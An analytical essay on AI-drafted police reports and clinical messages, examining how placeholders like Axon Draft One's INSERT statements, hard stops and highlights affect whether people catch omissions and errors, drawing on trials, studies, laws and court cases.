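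None of these experiments planted an error in a sentence next to a blank and measured how many people caught it, so they don't show whether people assume a completed form has been checked. But Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which people treated the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent, without weighing its content. Placeholders might have the same effect, since a draft that leaves the speed blank looks like the work of a system that leaves a blank wherever it might be wrong.

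## What has happened where police officers fill the blanks?

American police officers have been filling in blanks in AI-drafted reports since 2024, when Axon, the largest seller of body cameras to American police, launched Draft One. The software uses audio from the cameras to draft the narrative part of a police report. This narrative is often the only official account of an incident. Ferguson (2025) explains in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that it can influence whether a court finds grounds for an arrest, whether the suspect stays in custody and whether the case ends in a plea bargain.

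### From the recording to the signature

*Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs*, by Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Axon, describes the drafting process. Software transcribes the recording, and the officer enters the type of incident, the seriousness of any charge and whether there was an arrest. Axon keeps these entries from the language model so that the draft won't contain conclusions about the suspect. The model works from the transcript and writes an INSERT statement where the report needs a detail the transcript lacks. The officer must edit every INSERT statement before going on, then sign the finished text with their full name.

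Kulkarni and colleagues argue that this block gives officers an opportunity and an incentive to read the draft and change more than the placeholders, but they didn't test the block separately.

Many of the gaps exist because Draft One uses only audio. It can't detect that a driver's hands were shaking unless somebody mentioned it, so the INSERT statements tend to mark places for things that only the officer saw or did. These gaps are more like the missing speed in the collision report than the missing names.

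Axon's own study, *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives*, opens with a sample draft about a traffic stop in a school zone. The draft contains seven INSERT statements where the officer has to supply details such as how he measured the speed, what checks he made on the driver's licence, and why he gave a warning instead of a ticket.

Some of these blanks are more useful than others. How the officer measured the speed could matter a great deal if the driver disputed the stop. But another blank is for the condition of the licence "or any anomalies", which the officer can reasonably delete if the licence looked normal. Officers who see several blanks like that in every report may well get used to deleting them. The blank for the reason for the warning has a different drawback, because an officer who gave the warning without much thought has to come up with a reason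 afterwards.

None of the seven blanks is for the driver's name. The draft already calls him Mike, presumably because the officer said the name aloud. A name that the microphone picks up can go straight into the draft, along with any mistake about who was speaking. The software also inserts the name of whoever made the recording, and Axon tells officers to double-check it. In this sample, at least, a wrong name is more likely to appear in a finished sentence than in a blank.

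### Ways past the blanks

Officers can quickly delete an INSERT statement without answering it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, pointed this out in a July 2025 investigation that drew on police records and Axon's manuals, and Axon's guide from May 2026 shows that it is still possible. Clicking anywhere inside the brackets selects the whole statement, so deleting it is as quick as replacing it. An error message appears only if the officer tries to submit a report that still contains an INSERT statement. The software checks only that none is left, although Kulkarni and colleagues describe a requirement to edit each one.

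Deleting a blank also hides the omission. If the officer in the sample removes the placeholder for the speed measurement, the sentence in which the driver acknowledges the offence directly follows the one about the speed limit, and a supervisor has no sign that Draft One left a blank there.

Agencies can switch on two further safeguards. The first makes officers change a minimum share of the draft, from 10% to 40% of the words. Replacing an INSERT statement with text counts towards the minimum but deleting it doesn't, so officers have some reason to fill in the blank. However, they can also reach the minimum by cutting or moving other words, and an agency can choose a version that only recommends more changes.

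The second safeguard plants absurd sentences in the draft and blocks the report until the officer has removed them. One of Axon's examples is about a spy network of highly trained squirrels. The planted sentences are a type of seeded error, but finding them takes much less care than ordinary checking does. An officer could skim the draft, remove every absurd sentence and still miss a wrong street name. Agencies also have to turn this setting on. EFF obtained a screenshot of the settings at the Campbell Police Department in California, which listed three options as selected, and the planted sentences were not among them.

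Draft One has also produced an absurd sentence by accident. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026), a blog post, retells a television report from Heber City, Utah, where Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background of a police call and the draft said that the officer had turned into a frog. The police noticed the mistake, added more review and kept using AI. According to the post, nobody would approve that sentence, but an officer might approve a draft in which a suspect reached "into" his waistband instead of "toward" it, which could make an ambiguous movement look like an attempt to draw a gun.

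Prosecutors in King County, Washington, came across a more plausible error. According to Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion*, their September 2024 memo cited a Draft One report that placed an officer at a crime scene where the officer had not been. The officer completing the report could have filled in every blank correctly and still left the error in, because it was in a sentence that looked finished.

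Officers have also been able to get around the software's guardrails. Axon told the police department in Frederick, Colorado, that its engineers had found a bug that allowed this on at least three occasions. EFF's account doesn't identify the guardrail, so it may not have been the block on INSERT statements.

The last protection is the signature. Officers type their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report in detail and that it accurately represents their recollection. But they can copy up to half the draft, 250 characters at a time, before the software asks them to sign. Recollection is also a weak check on a draft that contains more than the officer remembers. *Cops are using AI to write reports* (Murphy and O'Brien, 2024) describes an Oklahoma City sergeant who praised a draft that included a fact he didn't remember hearing and would have needed the recording to check.

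When an agency creates a new role in Axon's system, people with that role can by default read transcripts and use Draft One, but can't watch or listen to the evidence. Until an administrator changes this, an officer with that role would have to fill in the blanks from memory and from the same transcript that the model used.

### The missing first drafts

When EFF investigated, Draft One did not save its original drafts. If an officer used another company's records system, the draft was gone once they had copied the text across and closed the browser tab. An Axon product manager explained at a public discussion that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. A colleague added that nobody expects an officer who uses a word processor to save every version. EFF replied that a Draft One report, unlike one written in a word processor, combines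 the work of two parties. EFF's argument seems stronger, particularly for gaps, because without the draft nobody can tell whether a false statement came from the model or the officer, or count how often officers delete the placeholders.

Axon has since changed the product. It announced a setting for December 2025 that lets American agencies keep the original draft. The setting is off by default and doesn't save the versions in between, but comparing a saved draft with the submitted report would show which placeholders the officer had replaced and which had disappeared. Agencies can now also produce a report on Draft One use across all their officers, which EFF had found they could not do.

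Another change makes saved drafts harder to interpret. Before writing, Draft One now analyses the transcript and prompts the officer for particular details. The suggestions in Axon's March 2026 version were more general. The officer can type or dictate answers, or skip this step. The model works the answers into the draft, and Axon doesn't store what the officer typed or dictated. If an officer gives a wrong name, it will appear in the saved draft as though the model had taken it from the recording.

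The guide presents these details as a way to save officers from revising the draft later. Axon's *Detailed description of use case Draft One customized rules* describes a plan for Draft One to learn each agency's style, which would also reduce manual edits. But Kulkarni and colleagues had counted on edits to make officers read the draft, so with fewer edits, officers would have fewer occasions to read it.

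When journalists and critics discussed drafts from Lafayette, Indiana, an Axon spokesperson objected that the police there had early access to the product, Techdirt reported. That is a fair reason not to judge today's Draft One by those drafts, but it doesn't show that later drafts are better. Neither Axon nor the Lafayette police provided information that would let outsiders compare them.

### Axon's comparison of reports

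Axon's own study is the main evidence for the quality of the finished reports. The company selected 59 narratives that officers had written alone and 59 that they had completed with Draft One, all from agencies that share data with it. The narratives were 150 to 1,200 words long and covered similar types of incident. Twenty-four outside experts in law enforcement, criminal law, and equity and inclusion rated them from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent) without knowing which ones involved Draft One.

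| Average rating | Officer alone | With Draft One |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.73 | 3.83 |
| Neutrality | 4.12 | 4.13 |
| Objectivity | 4.11 | 4.12 |
| Terminology | 3.97 | 4.20 |
| Coherence | 3.75 | 4.05 |
| Overall | 3.93 | 4.06 |

The differences in terminology (p = 0.033) and coherence (p = 0.019) were statistically significant. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if there were no real difference. But Axon tested five dimensions, which makes a low p-value by chance more likely, and neither result would remain significant after the usual corrections for this.

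Kulkarni and colleagues describe the same study as a comparison of 113 pairs of reports, which can't be right if there were only 59 of each kind. Two experts rated each report, making 118 ratings per group, so 113 is probably the number of ratings used to calculate each average.

Axon didn't assign officers to use Draft One at random. Those who used it may have been better writers, or may have used it for simpler incidents, and selecting similar types of incident only partly solves this. The experts also didn't rate accuracy, so a report that named the wrong driver in clear and neutral language could have scored well on all five dimensions.

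The completeness ratings are the most relevant to INSERT statements. If officers routinely deleted these placeholders without adding anything, their reports might look incomplete, and the rated reports did not. But the experts had not seen the incidents, so they could easily have overlooked a missing fact if nothing in the text hinted at it.

### A trial of writing speed

Draft One's main selling point has been speed. Kulkarni and colleagues report that users claimed to save about 22 minutes per report, or 42% of the usual writing time, and Axon claimed savings as high as 82% in its marketing.

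Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No man's hand*, tested the claim that Draft One saves time in a randomised trial with 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable result later. Only some of the officers could use Draft One, and they were no faster than the others, as measured by time stamps from the start of each report to its filing.

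Even so, Adams recalls in RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026) that about half of the officers who had used the tool said it saved them time. The trial's result had surprised him too. The department decided not to buy Draft One, which alone would have cost about 11% of the budget left after paying staff.

Officers saved no time overall. Barter, a Manchester police lieutenant and co-author, said in Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* that they probably spent any time the drafts saved on verifying and correcting them, and still had to enter data that the AI couldn't handle. If he is right, the result is encouraging for the safeguards, because officers who deleted every placeholder and signed at once should have finished early. But the trial measured only time, so the extra minutes could have gone into careful checking or into rewording sentences that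 were already correct.

Barter also remarked that Draft One leaves officers with "a lot less thinking to do", whereas cognitive forcing functions are supposed to make people think more. Adams, a former officer who has taught report writing, worries that people who review a text will remember the incident less well than people who write about it, and officers may have to testify a year or more later. He suggests that officers start with their own notes, use the model to put them in order, and then edit every sentence, which would be much more work than filling in seven blanks.

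Adams warned KQED against giving the trial too much weight, since it covered one agency and one outcome at one time. Draft One has changed since then, and the new questions before drafting could make officers faster or slower.

### What did supervisors notice?

In 2026 Adams and co-authors studied report quality with a stronger design than Axon's. They took 80 reports from a randomised trial, so officers had not chosen whether to use AI. Officers had written 20 of them with Draft One, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which opposes the technology. The reviewers were 92 police supervisors with the rank of sergeant or above, who had spent an average of 21.8 years approving reports. They completed 354 evaluations without knowing which reports involved AI, and when asked to guess, they did no better than chance.

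The AI-assisted reports were more complex and harder to read by computer measures, but supervisors' ratings did not correlate with either of two measures of complexity. One of these was Flesch Reading Ease, a formula based on word and sentence length.

The supervisors rated the two kinds of report about equally on the combined quality score. They rated the AI-assisted reports significantly lower on accuracy (p = 0.038), a difference that Adams estimates would move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. The estimates for AI-assisted reports were also lower on all six separate dimensions, which included clarity, completeness and usefulness. If there were no real difference and the six ratings were independent, all six would differ in the same direction only about 3% of the time.

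This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The accuracy result has the same weakness as Axon's results: it is one of several and would not remain statistically significant after the usual corrections for multiple comparisons. The six ratings were also hardly independent, since a supervisor who disliked a report probably marked it down on most of them. The accuracy ratings measure how accurate a report seemed to an experienced reader, not how many errors it contained when checked against a recording.

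The supervisors approved about 22% of the reports in each group, which matches earlier estimates of how many reports pass at the first attempt. A system that works from a transcript can't include what nobody said aloud, and the supervisors did rate the AI-assisted reports as less complete, but they approved them just as often. Adams and his co-authors conclude that supervisors applying their standards for quality don't catch the information missing from such a transcript, and that they need either retraining or other safeguards.

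Supervisors still sent back more than three-quarters of both the AI-assisted reports and the others. Lower marks for completeness did not lead to fewer approvals, but this finding rests on small numbers. If the evaluations were spread evenly, about 90 of them concerned AI-assisted reports and only about 20 of those ended in approval, so the study could have missed a real difference of several percentage points.

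The ACLU is more confident, and takes the ratings to mean that experienced police managers recognise that AI assistance makes reports less accurate and useful. If so, the managers did not act on it. An agency that relies on supervisors to catch what officers leave out should be more troubled by this inaction than by the ratings.

INSERT statements are supposed to fill this gap by prompting officers to add what the microphone missed. Neither Axon's comparison nor this one isolates their effect, because both compared reports written with the whole product to reports written without it, as did the trial of writing speed. No group used Draft One without placeholders, and nobody published a count of how many placeholders officers answered, deleted or answered wrongly. Without the INSERT statements, the AI-assisted reports might have been even less complete, or they might have been better if filling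 them in distracted officers from the rest of the report.

### New laws and wary prosecutors

Lawmakers have focused on making the AI's contribution to a report visible. California's governor signed Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Police who use AI to write a report must disclose this on every page, according to the news site Police1. *SB 524*, a summary by the law firm Aleshire & Wynder, explains that agencies must keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report. They must also record who used the AI and which audio or video it used.

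Supporters of the bill told the California Legislature that prosecutors who file charges usually rely almost entirely on police reports and don't investigate for themselves. A false statement that the officer misses may therefore not be checked again before someone is charged.

Draft One had not kept the drafts that California now requires, as EFF noted, so the law forced a change. Axon describes its retention setting as a response to such legislation. Californian agencies will accumulate pairs of drafts and finished reports, and researchers who can get access could use them to find out what officers do with INSERT statements. However, Californian police don't have to release their narratives to the public.

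Under the same law, an AI draft does not count as the officer's statement until it becomes the signed official report. After that, the model's sentences have the same standing as the facts the officer entered. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief who spoke on the RTI International podcast, said one of the worst outcomes would be an officer telling a court that the AI wrote the report and he merely signed it.

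Utah passed a law in 2025 too. According to EFF, it requires reports that involve AI to include a disclaimer, and officers must certify that they have checked them for accuracy. This makes the officer clearly responsible, but an officer can certify a report without checking it, just as they can delete a placeholder without filling in the missing information.

Prosecutors have taken different positions. After finding the report with the absent officer, King County's prosecutors announced that they would not accept narratives written with the help of AI, though they hoped to rely on such reports in the near future. In Michigan, where a small but growing number of police departments use these tools, Jones (2026) reported in September that the Wayne County prosecutor had urged caution (*Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*).

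The most recent dispute is in Maricopa County, Arizona. *Maricopa County court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report* (Hatchett, 2026) reports that the court released a drunk-driving suspect because the AI-generated report made it impossible to determine whether there was probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. Commissioner Daniel Fenzel, who made that decision, soon had a second case. Police in Gilbert had arrested someone on 12 November after a domestic disturbance, and the officer's report ended with a disclosure that Draft One had generated it and that the officer had reviewed and edited it.

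According to The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026), Fenzel found no probable cause for the most serious charge, aggravated assault. The main reason was that the narrative mentioned no specific threats and didn't establish that the alleged victim had reason to fear immediate injury, not that AI was involved. Fenzel did find probable cause for the lesser charges, but gave the evidence limited weight because he knew so little about how much the AI had contributed.

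The county's prosecutors had already emailed police agencies on 10 November. They suggested wording for a disclosure but admitted that they didn't know exactly what judges would expect, according to *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026). The officer would state that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" for matters such as grammar and organisation, and that all the facts came from the officer's own investigation.

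An officer who used Draft One would find it hard to sign this without misgivings, because the model selects which parts of a recording to include and writes the first account of them, rather than just tidying the officer's prose. A court also couldn't tell from the wording which facts the officer had added in the blanks. The original draft would be more useful to a commissioner in Fenzel's position, if the agency had turned on the setting that saves it.

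## What has happened where clinicians finish AI drafts?

Draft One marks at least some of the facts missing from its recordings. The AI drafts that clinicians finish, such as replies to patients and appointment notes, usually arrive as complete prose with no marked gaps, so the clinician has to notice what is missing. Hospital record systems have had marked blanks for years in the templates clinicians use for routine notes, but no published trial seems to have compared marked blanks with unmarked omissions.

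### How the drafts arrive

Epic, whose record software many American hospitals use, offers a tool that drafts replies to patients' online messages. According to Washington University in St. Louis (WashU), the tool bases each draft on the message and relevant parts of the medical record. A member of the care team then reviews, edits or discards the draft, and the AI never sends anything itself.

Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, studied an early version at UC San Diego. Doctors saw the draft with the patient's message and could click "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply". By default, the reply ended with a statement that part of it was generated automatically and that the doctor had reviewed and edited it.

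One of these drafts left work unfinished without any placeholder. It included a promise to the patient that the doctor would review the records and report back on whether more lab tests were needed. The doctor checked the records and replaced the promise with the answer that no tests were needed before the next appointment. If the doctor had sent the draft unchanged, it would have read well, but the patient would have been waiting for a review that nothing reminded the doctor to do. A placeholder such as [INSERT whether tests are due] would have made the unfinished work obvious.

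Other drafts lack something that only the patient knows. Researchers at Dartmouth compared AI drafts with the way doctors reply, using 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care doctors. The drafts often skipped follow-up questions, according to Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*. If a patient writes that her knee hurts, the right reply may be to ask when it started, which the doctor can't learn from her record. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend more time editing such drafts than writing their own replies.

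In San Diego, doctors with access to drafts spent about 22% longer reading before they started a reply, but the time they spent replying did not change significantly. The median reading time rose from about 26 seconds to 31. Five extra seconds is not long enough to check a draft against a medical record, but doctors could also check while they edited, and the figure includes messages where they ignored the draft.

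Software such as Abridge listens to appointments and drafts the notes. Abridge is the product that recorded a spouse's transplant status as the patient's own. More than 550 clinicians use it at the University of Chicago, according to UChicago Medicine's *AI in the exam room*. Like Draft One, it can miss anything nobody says aloud.

### Blanks that can stop a signature

In Epic's templates, three asterisks mark a place for free text, and drop-down lists offer a choice of set phrases. Clinicians press F2 to complete them, according to a University of Kentucky guide (2023). Northern Light Health's *Managing Auto Text* (2025) describes a similar system in which an underscore marks the missing text and F3 jumps to it.

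These keys help clinicians find the blanks but don't make anyone fill them. Whether clinicians can continue without filling a blank depends on the software and its settings. Connect Care's *Documentation SmartTools*, a guide for people who build templates in Alberta's Epic system, describes several rules for unfilled blanks. DocNow's *Signing Notes* describes a stricter rule in another product.

| System | Type of blank | What happens if the clinician leaves it |
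|---|---|---|
| Connect Care | Required list | The clinician can't save the note |
| Connect Care | Instruction in curly brackets | The clinician can't sign until they delete it |
| Connect Care | Optional list | It disappears when the clinician signs |
| DocNow | Required text field or drop-down list | The "Sign" button stays disabled |

The disappearing list is the riskiest of these for information that matters. A reader of the signed note can't tell whether the clinician considered a question that someone thought worth including in the template. In the collision report, the equivalent would be "[INSERT speed]" vanishing when the handler pressed "send". Connect Care blocks clinicians from signing until they delete instructions by hand. Because this slows them down, its own guide suggests getting around the block by attaching an instruction to a dummy optional list that removes itself.

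The effectiveness of a hard stop also depends on what counts as a completed field. FHCP's *Community User SmartTools* says users can type over the three asterisks or delete them. If deleting them counts as completing the field, the hard stop has the same loophole as Draft One's.

Record systems can fill some blanks without the clinician's help. In Connect Care, typing ".lname" inserts the current patient's last name. Corti, which supplies AI for medical documentation, explains how to make its model write a code such as ".vitals" in a draft note. If the hospital has set this up, Epic can replace the code with the patient's vital signs when the clinician refreshes the note, so the model never has to copy a blood pressure reading. The same method could supply the name in a greeting, although it would insert the wrong name if the clinician had the wrong patient's record open.

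None of these guides includes figures on how often clinicians fill the blanks correctly, delete them or guess. They show that medical software can block an unfinished note, but not that blocking it makes notes more accurate.

### Which drafts do clinicians use?

The largest study of errors in drafted replies comes from Stanford. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) collected 146,681 sets of messages dating from October 2024 to January 2025, each containing a patient's message, the AI draft and the clinician's final reply. They used a language model to help develop a list of 59 kinds of error, from a wrong name in the greeting to a failure to recognise an emergency.

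They then had a model look for these errors in 1,570 more drafts from the collection. To help it judge each draft, they showed it up to five similar past messages and the clinicians' replies. Clinicians had used 132 of the drafts and discarded the other 1,438. The used drafts contained 36 errors (0.27 per draft), and the discarded ones contained 989 (0.69 per draft).

Some kinds of error were rarer in the used drafts, and others were slightly more common. The last column of the table shows these differences as numbers of drafts.

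| Error in the draft | Difference in used drafts (percentage points) | Equivalent among the 132 used drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's question not fully answered | −8.0 | About 11 fewer |
| Lack of empathy | −4.0 | About 5 fewer |
| Wrong-patient data | −2.4 | About 3 fewer |
| Wrong name in the greeting | −2.3 | About 3 fewer |
| Need for more urgent care missed | +1.1 | 1 or 2 more |
| Wrong guideline or standard of care | +0.9 | About 1 more |
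| No advice on when to seek further help | +0.4 | Less than 1 more |
| Other possible diagnoses left out | +0.3 | Less than 1 more |

Chen and colleagues expected obvious flaws to deter clinicians from using a draft and subtle ones to go unnoticed, and this is broadly what they found. Yet use fell most when a draft left a patient's question unanswered, which is also a form of missing content. This is probably because clinicians can compare the draft with the patient's message. If the patient asked two questions and the draft answers one, the omission is almost as easy to see as a wrong name. But the message may contain nothing to remind a busy doctor to add "go to the emergency department if the swelling gets worse".

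There is very little evidence for the second half of this pattern. The four increases total about four drafts, and one or two different decisions could have erased any of them. The falls in wrong names and in wrong-patient data also rest on about three drafts each.

The labels are also doubtful. A physician checked 100 of the messages, and the model's list of errors exactly matched the physician's for only 50. The physician agreed with 59 of the 134 specific errors the model reported, and found 43 others that the model missed. The model reported privacy or security errors in seven messages where the physician found none, which casts some doubt on its count of wrong-patient data.

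Even if every label were correct, the study would not show that clinicians discarded drafts because of the errors. They might have used drafts mainly for simple messages, where the AI had less to get wrong, and never read many of the others. The study also does not show what patients received, because the model checked only the drafts for errors. A doctor who started from a draft without emergency advice may have added that advice before sending the reply.

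Clinicians typically use few of the drafts these tools produce. In a New York health system, 75 health professionals used 19.4% of them, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). Clinicians can ignore a bad draft, a protection that officers lack when they have to fill in a placeholder. The Stanford comparison reflects this freedom to ignore drafts as much as any skill at finding errors.

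### Four errors in a simulated inbox

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when doctors work through drafts that contain known errors. Their participants were 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area, as PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises. Each doctor handled 18 simulated patient messages with AI drafts, four of which contained errors:

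- One misspelt the name of a drug.
- One gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination.
- One overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors in the AI drafts, and on average they missed about two-thirds of them. Only one doctor corrected all four. Depending on the error, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent the faulty draft unchanged, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

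These figures imply that some doctors edited a faulty draft but left the error in. For each faulty draft, at least 13 doctors missed the error and at most nine sent the draft unedited, so at least four must have changed something else. An edit is therefore poor evidence that someone has checked the text. This is also a reason to doubt the value of requiring officers to change a minimum share of their reports.

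The results don't fit neatly with the idea that visible errors are much easier to catch. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the misspelt drug name. Only five noticed the ketoacidosis, which was harder to catch because the draft left out that dangerous possibility and gave generic advice about stomach viruses. But with so few participants and one example of each error, the difference between five doctors and at most seven means little.

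The simulation probably overstates how often doctors send such drafts untouched. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that in trials with real patients, few clinicians used the drafts, and nearly all drafts needed editing. In one pilot covered by *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. Participants in the simulation dealt with fictional patients and faced no real medical consequences.

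Every participant also worked with AI drafts, so the study can't show how many errors the drafts caused. Some doctors might have missed the ketoacidosis even when writing from scratch. The doctors' confidence was still a poor check on errors. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

### What visit notes leave out

Drafted notes present a different problem, because the clinician was usually in the room with the patient. UCHealth's *How an AI note‑taking tool helps doctors focus fully on their patients* describes a doctor at the Colorado health system who noticed that his software had written "nitroglycerin", a heart drug, for a patient taking the antibiotic nitrofurantoin, and corrected it. He could compare the note with what he knew about the patient, whereas Biro's participants had only the messages and any information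 the simulation supplied.

Omissions may be more common in these notes than invented content, which gets most of the attention. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (Menz, Scarfo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of 14 AI-written notes that found more than 20 errors per note, over 80% of them omissions. Kaiser Permanente, which provides the software to more than 25,000 clinicians, told KFF Health News that it had found invented content to be "quite rare".

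Menz and colleagues tested how much an AI system misses when it has only audio. Pharmacists acted out 100 interviews about the medicines a patient was taking, with the boxes and bottles on hand, and one of them recorded each interview with camera glasses. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro filled in a form from the video, and again from the sound alone. The researchers compared 2,160 entries with forms that pharmacists had completed from the recordings.

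With sound alone, the model got 81% of the entries right and made 410 errors. In 358 of them it left out a value or marked it as unknown, and in the other 52 it entered a wrong value. It was least accurate on the strength and form of a medicine, with only 28% correct, because people rarely read out everything on a label. With video, the model got 98% of all entries right and left out only ten.

Many of the 358 omissions were probably correct blanks by the standard Zhu and colleagues applied to battery data. If nobody said "20 milligrams" aloud, a system given only the audio of the conversation should not enter a strength. Menz and colleagues counted the blank as an error because the label was visible in the video. But the blank would still be useful to a clinician, because it shows which fact is missing and the box is the obvious place to find it.

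Of the 46 errors that remained with video, 36 were wrong values, including nine wrong dates of birth and one wrong name. A hard stop would not have caught these because the fields were filled. Adding video removed nearly all the blanks but reduced wrong values only from 52 to 36, a difference that could be chance. A hospital might do better to take the name and date of birth from its own records, as Connect Care does with a patient's last name, than to have a model transcribe them.

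The recordings came from quiet rooms with good lighting and newly printed labels. The researchers had also refined their instructions to the model using video, which put the sound-only version at a disadvantage. They tested the system's output but not whether clinicians would notice its errors. Clinicians could have resolved all ten omissions in the video version using the transcript and pictures the system supplied, but nobody measured how many would check them.

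### When an omission becomes a denial

An omission can also become a false statement. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) staged five medical appointments in English and Spanish with an interpreter who made 20 scripted mistakes. Two commercial AI scribes then drafted notes from the recordings. Nine of the mistakes were omissions, of which six affected one scribe's notes and seven the other's.

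In one scene, the patient said in Spanish that he didn't hear very well and sometimes had a ringing in his right ear. The interpreter passed on only the ringing. One product's note left out the hearing loss. The other's recorded "no other hearing problems", which would give the next doctor a reason not to ask about his hearing.

In another scene, the clinician asked about black stools, which can be a sign of internal bleeding, and about bright red blood. The interpreter translated only the part about red blood, and the patient said no. Both notes recorded that the patient had no black stools. Even though the clinician was in the room, this mistake would be very hard for them to catch, because they had asked about both and heard one "no".

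The software sometimes did better than the interpreter. One product picked up a child's wheezing and the yellow crust on a rash directly from the Spanish, although the interpreter had mentioned neither. Rabotin and colleagues counted false denials as mistakes carried into the notes. Without these, the number of omissions that affected the notes falls from six to four for one product and from seven to six for the other. The study covered only 20 mistakes, so it shows that such errors happen but is too small to estimate how often.

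The right entry for the black stools would have been "not established." To produce it, the software would have had to detect that the patient never heard the question, which a product that can recover "wheezing" from the Spanish might be able to do.

### Which omissions could a placeholder mark?

A blank for a tablet's strength and a missing warning about a blood clot create different risks. A clinician can see the blank, even if they then fill it wrongly or delete it, whereas the missing warning may not occur to anyone. The Stanford results offer some support for treating these risks separately, since clinicians seemed to avoid drafts whose faults they could see by comparing them with the message. In the simulation, however, people missed visible faults too.

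Placeholders can turn one risk into the other only where designers know in advance what a document should contain. UNC Health in North Carolina was working with Epic on a way to flag for clinicians the parts of a draft that the AI was least equipped to answer, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How UNC Health's Epic InBasket pilot will inform the way AI is used in EHRs*. This could work for a question about a form that the AI can't access, but it is harder for unwritten local habits, such as which nurse handles a certain kind of request. Chen and colleagues found that their model often overlooked mistakes of this sort.

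A hospital could require every reply about a painful, swollen leg to include a field for when to seek emergency care, which might have prompted more of Biro's participants to think of a clot. But the same field would usually be pointless in a reply about a vaccination, and doctors who saw it every day might delete it as routinely as officers can delete a blank for "any anomalies".

The child with ketoacidosis is the hardest case. The AI had mistaken the illness for a stomach bug, so it would have chosen placeholders to match, perhaps one for how much the child was drinking and another for when to call back. A doctor could fill in both correctly and still send the parents the wrong diagnosis.

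## Would a question, a warning or a list of choices work better than a blank?

When a designer knows that a draft lacks a fact, such as Doyle's disputed speed, the software could leave a blank, ask the claims handler a question, put in a figure and mark it as doubtful, or offer a short list of choices.

| Method | What the handler sees | What the handler must know | What the handler can get wrong |
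|---|---|---|---|
| Open blank | "[INSERT speed]" | Which speed the sentence means and where to find it | Guessing, entering the speed at impact instead of the speed before braking, or deleting the blank |
| Question | "How fast was Doyle driving before she braked?" | The answer, but not how to word it | Answering carelessly, or missing a mistake when the model writes the answer in |
| Marked value | "45 mph", highlighted | Whether 45 is right | Accepting a wrong figure, or trusting everything without a highlight |
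| Short list | "30 mph / 45 mph / unknown" | Enough to tell the options apart | Picking a plausible wrong option, especially if the right one is missing |

No published study seems to have tried a blank, a question, a warning and a list of choices on the same missing fact. The existing experiments test one or two of these, mostly with complete AI answers, so any ranking is partly guesswork.

### A visible answer is hard to ignore

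People who can see an answer rarely leave a question open. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films. Everyone could leave an answer blank or write that they didn't know. In the last experiment, some participants automatically saw an AI's answer, which was almost always wrong.

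Without the AI, people left 35% of the questions open and got 27% right. When they saw its answer, they left 1% open and got 7% right. People who saw the AI's answer did slightly better when a right answer earned ten cents and a wrong one cost ten cents, leaving 7% open and getting 14% right.

The researchers chose questions that the AI would get wrong, so the experiment doesn't measure how much people lose when a designer hides a good answer. The screen also didn't mark the answers as doubtful. Still, the result is a strong reason not to fill a field with a guess when "unknown" may be the honest entry.

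Blanks can also change how people treat the parts the AI does fill in. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight financial decisions. For some participants, the AI replied "No advice available" to two of the first six decisions. These participants had read beforehand that it would advise only when its input was likely to help. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions. Among people who rated their own financial skill highly, those who had seen gaps switched to the AI's choice 53% of the time, compared with 38% for those who had always received advice. Among everyone else, the rate was lower after gaps (68% compared with 73%), but this difference could be due to chance.

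All the advice was sound, so accepting more of it did no harm, but in a real draft it might. An experienced handler who sees a blank for the speed could more readily believe the next sentence, in which Lund turns left, even if it is wrong. The researchers had placed the gaps at random rather than letting the AI choose when to advise, so the gaps were no reason to trust the advice more.

### When highlighting helps

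Highlighting keeps the AI's value on the page and marks it for checking, which can work well if the highlights are accurate. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) had 12 people answer quiz questions using AI answers about a fictional company, with the source documents a click away. They got 78% right without highlights and 84% when suspect sentences had a coloured background. The score was 88% with separate colours for contradicted and unsupported statements, and 87% when short explanations were added. The only clear difference was between having no highlights and having some, although participants tended to rank the version with explanations as the most useful.

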